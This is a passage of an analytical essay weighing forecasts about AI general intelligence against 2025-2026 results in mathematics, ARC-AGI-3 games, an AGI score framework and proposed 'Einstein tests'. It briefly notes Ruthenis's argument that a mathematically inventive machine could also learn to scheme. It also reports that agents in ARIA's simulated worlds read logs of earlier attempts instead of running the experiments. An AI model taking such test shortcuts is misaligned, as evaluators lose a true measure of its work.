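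He gave no date for the proof, and most people who guessed a date put it far too late. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records gave only a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

Yudkowsky was also right that GPT-4 would not produce sound and correct science papers. His doubts about GPT-5 are harder to judge. In 2025, before GPT-5, the company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at a machine learning conference. One was good enough for acceptance, although Sakana later found mistakes in the paper's citations. GPT-5 did not regularly write sound papers by itself, but later models in the same family solved open problems in mathematics and helped with physics.

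By October 2026, OpenAI's model had written hundreds of mathematics papers, many with computer-checked proofs. If we extend Yudkowsky's doubt to all later language models, it was wrong about mathematics. Whether it was wrong about experimental science remains open. Robin came close. It produced the hypotheses, experimental plans, analyses and main figures for a paper, but people did the laboratory work and wrote the text. Yudkowsky had also said that a system able to write such papers would probably no longer be safely shallow, so the success of these models doesn't by itself refute his wider theory.

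Ngo expected theorem-proving to become superhuman before AGI. It has become superhuman, but whether that happened before AGI depends on whether the models that did it count as AGI. OpenAI still treats an automated AI researcher as a goal for March 2028, so by its own account, superhuman theorem-proving came before an AI that could do its researchers' work.

His forecast for programming has come true in contests. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main programming competition for university students, where the best human team solved 11. The forecast has only partly come true in professional work. Agents write code much faster than people and can finish many tasks that would take a person a day, but OpenAI's researchers still had to help with most of the jobs they gave them.

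Ngo's forecast for scientific research is the least settled. AI outperforms people at solving mathematical problems, at predicting protein structures and weather, and in a few searches for better recipes. It is not yet better at choosing a question, designing an experiment that could prove a theory wrong, or working out what an unexpected result means. A clear test would be whether AI systems can do all three repeatedly in one experimental field, with other laboratories confirming their findings at least as often as those of the field's best human groups.

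## Is this general intelligence or a substitute for it?

By late 2026, language models could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet they still needed human help with much of everyday research. People explain this uneven record in four main ways. Some think the models make up for modest intelligence with enormous knowledge. Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, thinks general intelligence is a distinct property that a system either has or lacks, and that language models lack it. Ngo thinks memorised patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Others think intelligence is a large number of skills with no core.

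### Knowledge in place of intelligence

In 2025, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, started the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's concession about the human range. One participant suggested that mental performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Language models are trained on far more text than any person has read, including many worked examples of how to solve problems. The participant thought this knowledge hid how unintelligent the models were, judging by how much data they need to learn something, including all their training data.

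An invented formula shows how the trade might work. Let performance be

*P* = *I* × log₁₀ *K*,

where *I* is intelligence and *K* is the number of pages read. A person with an *I* of 10 who has read 10,000 pages scores 40. A model with an *I* of 4 needs ten billion pages to match that. To raise the score to 50, the person needs to be a quarter more intelligent, while the model needs over 300 times as many pages. On this account, models cross the human range slowly because they are adding knowledge, and a small difference between brains could still separate the village idiot from Einstein.

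If this is right, a model should do surprisingly badly on problems where its training data isn't much help. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses problems of this kind, in which a model has to write or repair proofs in a tiny artificial logic whose rules fit in a short prompt and whose symbols stand for nothing. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME contest, slightly more than the larger o3. On one of the logic tasks, o4-mini scored 6% and o3 22%, and o4-mini consistently finished in the bottom half of 24 models. Models also often wrote a faulty step into a proof and then rejected the same step when given it alone.

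This fits the account only partly. OpenAI let o4-mini run Python code in the contest, whereas code is little help with the logic problems. o4-mini is also smaller than o3, so it probably stores fewer facts. Its contest score more likely came from training on contest problems than from training on a broad range of text.

This account has difficulty defining what counts as knowledge. The participant wondered whether intelligence might just be "procedural knowledge of how to solve problems". If knowing how to reason counts as knowledge, then saying that models rely on knowledge only means that they learned to reason from text, which Ngo would accept. The account needs a measure of intelligence separate from knowledge, and the only one it offers is how much data a system needs to learn.

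### A threshold that models have not crossed

In a 2023 essay, Ruthenis wrote that he thinks minds have a threshold similar to one in computers. A machine with a few basic operations and enough memory can run any program, while a machine that lacks one of them can't, however fast it is. A generally intelligent mind can form a concept of something quite new and immediately use it to make plans. An animal has to taste a new fruit to learn whether it is good, but a person can hear the rules of a new game and work out good moves before playing.

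He described a language model as a huge tree of ready-made methods with blanks to fill in. If a prompt gives an invented word the value −1, the model puts the word in the blank for a variable's name and does the arithmetic. Training supplies so many methods that it is hard to find a problem that none of them fits. But in his view the model can't create a new method without further training.

Ruthenis's account makes two predictions that the others don't. The first is that current types of models should never build layer upon layer of new concepts, however large they become. The second is that when a system acquires the missing property, its abilities should jump in every field at once. He therefore rejects the idea that a narrow system could do deep science. He argues that a machine able to invent a new field of mathematics would also be able to learn to scheme, and that a machine unable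 to invent one would be "not much use".

One reader objected that mathematicians score higher than other people on tests of autistic traits, so someone can be very good with abstractions and still have difficulty with people. Ruthenis could answer that he is talking about what a mind can learn, not what it is already good at. But a system that could learn to manipulate people and hasn't is still narrow in its performance.

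Other readers doubted the comparison with computers. The threshold for running any program is very low, and programmers have long combined such machines with planning software without getting anything intelligent. One suggested that a gradual change could look like a threshold. Suppose each new idea leads, on average, to *r* further useful ideas. The total that follows from one idea, including itself, is

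1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

The total is 2 ideas when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *r* is 1, the series never ends. A system whose *r* rose steadily would seem to produce few ideas for years and then suddenly produce many more.

In late 2023, Ruthenis described a result that would be significant evidence against his view. An AI writing a program would run into a mathematical problem nobody has solved. It would recognise the gap, work out the theory it needs, split off smaller problems, build new concepts on top of one another and produce a working program. This would have to happen often, in most fields, and without people tailoring the task to the AI.

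The mathematics of 2026 meets some of these conditions. OpenAI's October results nearly all came from single prompts, and one of the proofs built on two others. But people supplied the problems, and the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis introduced no new concepts. Ruthenis can therefore still say that no model has crossed his threshold, but then systems below it can do far more mathematics than he expected. If models have crossed it, there has been no obvious jump in their other abilities. He did allow for a weak form of general intelligence that at first has little effect on what a system does, but this makes it very hard to tell from outside whether a model has crossed the threshold.

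### A gradual slope, or no core at all

On Ngo's 2021 account, a system can memorise more and more patterns only by starting to understand them, so its understanding deepens by degrees. If so, performance on unfamiliar problems should rise fairly steadily as training improves, without a jump. A model that gets better at one kind of unfamiliar problem should also get a little better at others.

In the 2025 discussion, another participant denied that there was any core for models to approach. They thought three years of AI progress had steadily added evidence against one. Experiments comparing human infants with chimpanzees find that infants stand out more for copying other people, even when the action is pointless, than for solving problems. Scientists who are brilliant in one field can also be foolish in another. Linus Pauling, for example, won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted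 large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer.

If models have only skills, they should improve where developers supply practice and stay poor elsewhere, and success at one type of unfamiliar puzzle should carry over to very little else. But this account doesn't limit what counts as a skill. If it includes a few as broad as "work out the rules of a strange game by trying things", it predicts nearly the same results as Ngo's.

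### Games that nobody had seen before

ARC Prize's 2026 games, which have no instructions or stated goals, seemed at first to support the view that models rely on knowledge. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in May, both models scored below 0.5%. The next OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still did very badly at the games, but it proved the cycle double cover conjecture. This old conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any one link is cut, we can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice.

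Part of the explanation was the test software, which didn't preserve the model's reasoning from one request to the next. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported higher scores when the software kept that reasoning and let the model condense long histories. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted the settings as fair because any customer could use them and OpenAI hadn't developed them for the test.

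Scores then rose very quickly. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date | Standard software | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

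The way Astra played is some evidence against Ruthenis's view. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a short list of logical rules and invented its own notation for them, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When its reasoning was preserved, it used about half as many actions per level as the median person, on average. That looks a lot like forming a concept of something new and planning with it. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win, but found that once a model had figured out how a game works, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

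Ruthenis wrote in 2023 that success at a new game wouldn't prove much, because the game might closely resemble ones in the training data. Some evidence supports this concern. Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in the test puzzles of the first ARC set also appears in its practice puzzles. The foundation's own technical report, *ARC Prize 2025*, concluded that the reasoning of leading models still depended on what their training covered. Outsiders also don't know how many similar games AI companies built for practice after the new test appeared in March.

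Like the Tiny Recursive Model, some other very narrow systems do well at the older ARC puzzles. Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using little except the puzzles, and it solved 44% of the first set. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33% of a public version of the second set with a program that contains no neural network and costs a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% by December. None of these systems can do anything like research, whereas Astra can also write software and prove theorems, so its success at unfamiliar games is stronger evidence of general intelligence.

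The leap from under 1% to nearly 100% in about four months does not clearly favour a threshold over Ngo's gradual slope, because ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success, and such scores can make steady progress look sudden. If a score were the square of the ratio of human moves to machine moves, for example, a model that went from ten times as many moves as a person to twice as many would rise from 1% to 25%. The May models also never ran with their reasoning preserved, so some of the leap comes from a change in the test.

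Finding out whether the success carries over requires a different kind of test. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* argues that any fixed set of questions covers "only one narrow sliver of intelligence", and suggests that a judge should invent tasks on the day of the test. ARC Prize plans a fourth set for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. If Astra's successors did badly on it until companies trained for it, that would considerably strengthen the view that there are only skills. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were already complaining about Astra's failures when it had just completed every game.

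### How much experience does a model need?

A child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, roughly 100,000 times as many. This gap is the best evidence that models use knowledge in place of intelligence.

Astra seems to show the opposite, since it learned its games from less experience than people needed. Both can be true, because the first comparison counts all the training and the second counts only the experience the finished model needs. People also come to a new game with years of play behind them and a brain that evolution shaped. Ngo's genomic bottleneck implies that people inherit mainly a very good way of learning, since the whole human genome takes up only about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent appears to be a much worse way of learning that can still produce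 a good learner.

The networks' need for so many examples may also be less of a problem than it looks. In the 2025 discussion, the participant who doubted that intelligence has a core noted that game-playing networks are perhaps 100 times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than a brain. Larger networks learn more from each example. Computers can also generate games so easily that few researchers have tried hard to train networks on fewer. The gap with people could therefore come from network size and lack of effort. If so, it should shrink as networks grow, which we wouldn't expect if some essential mechanism were missing.

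### Ten abilities, and a zero for memory

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed defining AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, adapted tests for each, and made each ability worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
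|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues first gave GPT-5 a score of 58% and later lowered it to 57%. The total matters less than the scores for each ability, because weighting the abilities equally is only a convention. A system with full marks in nine abilities and a zero in memory would score 90%, but it could not learn a job. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of "capability contortions", in which a strength in one ability hides a weakness in another. For example, a model that can't store memories can reread a very long record of what has happened so far. This is also substitution, but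 it replaces lasting memory with a good memory for the present conversation, and it isn't evidence either way about how well the model reasons.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly compares today's AI to a goldfish in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, because what a model looks up doesn't change the model and is gone after the session. The ARC games show that this forgetting can easily be mistaken for poor reasoning, since Astra's score rose 37 points when the software stopped discarding the model's thoughts.

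Memory should matter most in long jobs where conditions keep changing, such as running a shop. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and lost money. Later that year, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly made a profit. In December 2026, the site that published Faisal's article reported that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours and lost money in every one, but many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first four days.

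OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks suggest that length isn't the main obstacle. If an agent had a constant chance of failing in each hour, its success rate on tasks twice as long would be the square of the original rate. The October rate of 46% for tasks of two to four hours would then fall to about 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the actual rate was 35%. The agents seem unable to do some types of task at any length but able to keep working on others for a long time. The many-skills view predicts this uneven pattern, though researchers' choices about which long tasks to hand over could also produce it.

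### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Hassabis has proposed a test of invention that a model should not be able to pass by repeating what it has read. Developers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) suggest doing the same for other great discoveries, and they would let the AI ask for the results of experiments that people could have done at the time.

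In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) thinks language models have mastered finding patterns and are quickly mastering deduction. He thinks they might still fail because they have no mechanism for inventing a new explanation, such as general relativity, when there is little data to suggest it.

The theory makes a pass fairly easy to recognise. Astronomers in 1911 knew that Mercury's orbit slowly turns, by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity gives an extra turn per orbit of

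6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *M* is the mass of the Sun, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is half the length of the orbit and *e* measures how stretched it is. This comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds, and Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, which makes 43. The theory also says that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice what Einstein had calculated in 1911. A model that derived both numbers from one set of equations would hardly have done so by luck.

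But the cut-off date makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein's central idea, that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, dates from 1907. The geometry he needed was in print by 1901, although he began to use it only after the mathematician Marcel Grossmann directed him to it in 1912. So the training data would include the leap that Zahavy considers impossible for a model. Einstein still had to connect the idea to the geometry and search for the right equations, which resembles what models did in mathematics in 2026. A cut-off of 1904, before special relativity, would require more invention.

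Researchers have trained several models on old texts, but so far these models are much too weak to attempt this. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that TypewriterLM, which has a cut-off of 1913, does about as well on a school science quiz as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. It also reports that even the largest historical models recall only a modest share of the events before their cut-off. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion weights, was the best at judging which phrasing belongs to the period, but it scored only about 20% to 23% on knowledge questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern general model, scored 98% on them. A modern model about half Talkie's size scored only 25.5%, so the old texts can't fully explain Talkie's low score.

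*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that answers questions about topics outside its training data in flawless grammar but makes no sense. It explains the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials setting manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. We would expect this if Ruthenis's picture of ready-made methods is right, though a small model with little data might do the same on any of the four accounts.

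TypewriterLM's developers also tested historical models and found that they contained some facts from after their cut-off dates. Another model, GPT-1900, learned to answer questions by training on replies written by modern models, and those replies could carry modern ideas.

Both problems limit what the test could show. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that models of this kind can make such discoveries when they have enough to learn from. With only old texts, even a capable kind of model might fail 95% of the time. A failure would then lower our estimate only to about 49%. If leaked physics would also let any model pass 5% of the time, a pass would raise our estimate only to about 66%. To learn much from either result, developers need data with almost no leaked physics, and either far more old text or models that learn more from less.

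A critic of Ruthenis suggested getting around the data shortage by training a model on modern text with a single field removed, such as computational complexity theory, then giving it the problems that led people to create that field. This keeps nearly all the data, but text on neighbouring subjects would still contain traces of the field. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, instead gives agents simulated worlds with hidden rules to discover, so the test doesn't depend on past discoveries. But in early runs where old logs were accessible, agents sometimes read about previous attempts instead of running new experiments.

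### When "shallow" means whatever machines can do

In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent and might prefer to talk about poetry. When Deep Blue began to win games against Kasparov, he decided that chess needed less thought than he had believed. If people decide that a task was shallow each time a machine succeeds at something thought to require deep reasoning, no result could ever count against the claim that machines are shallow.

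The verdict on chess was fair because separate evidence supported it. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. The ring trick is similar evidence about KataGo, since a program with a deep grasp of Go would not keep losing to it. To call the mathematics of 2026 shallow in the same sense, someone would have to find problems close to the solved ones that the same models can't do, or show that the skill disappears when the notation changes. The artificial logic problems provide some evidence of this kind, but the models that failed at them were older and weaker than those that produced the autumn's proofs.

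It also helps when people state their views in advance. Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed in 2021 that mathematics was probably shallower than science, so they can't be accused of downgrading it after machines succeeded at it. In 2023 Ruthenis, who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook, used mathematics as his example of a subject where a system without general intelligence would be of little use.
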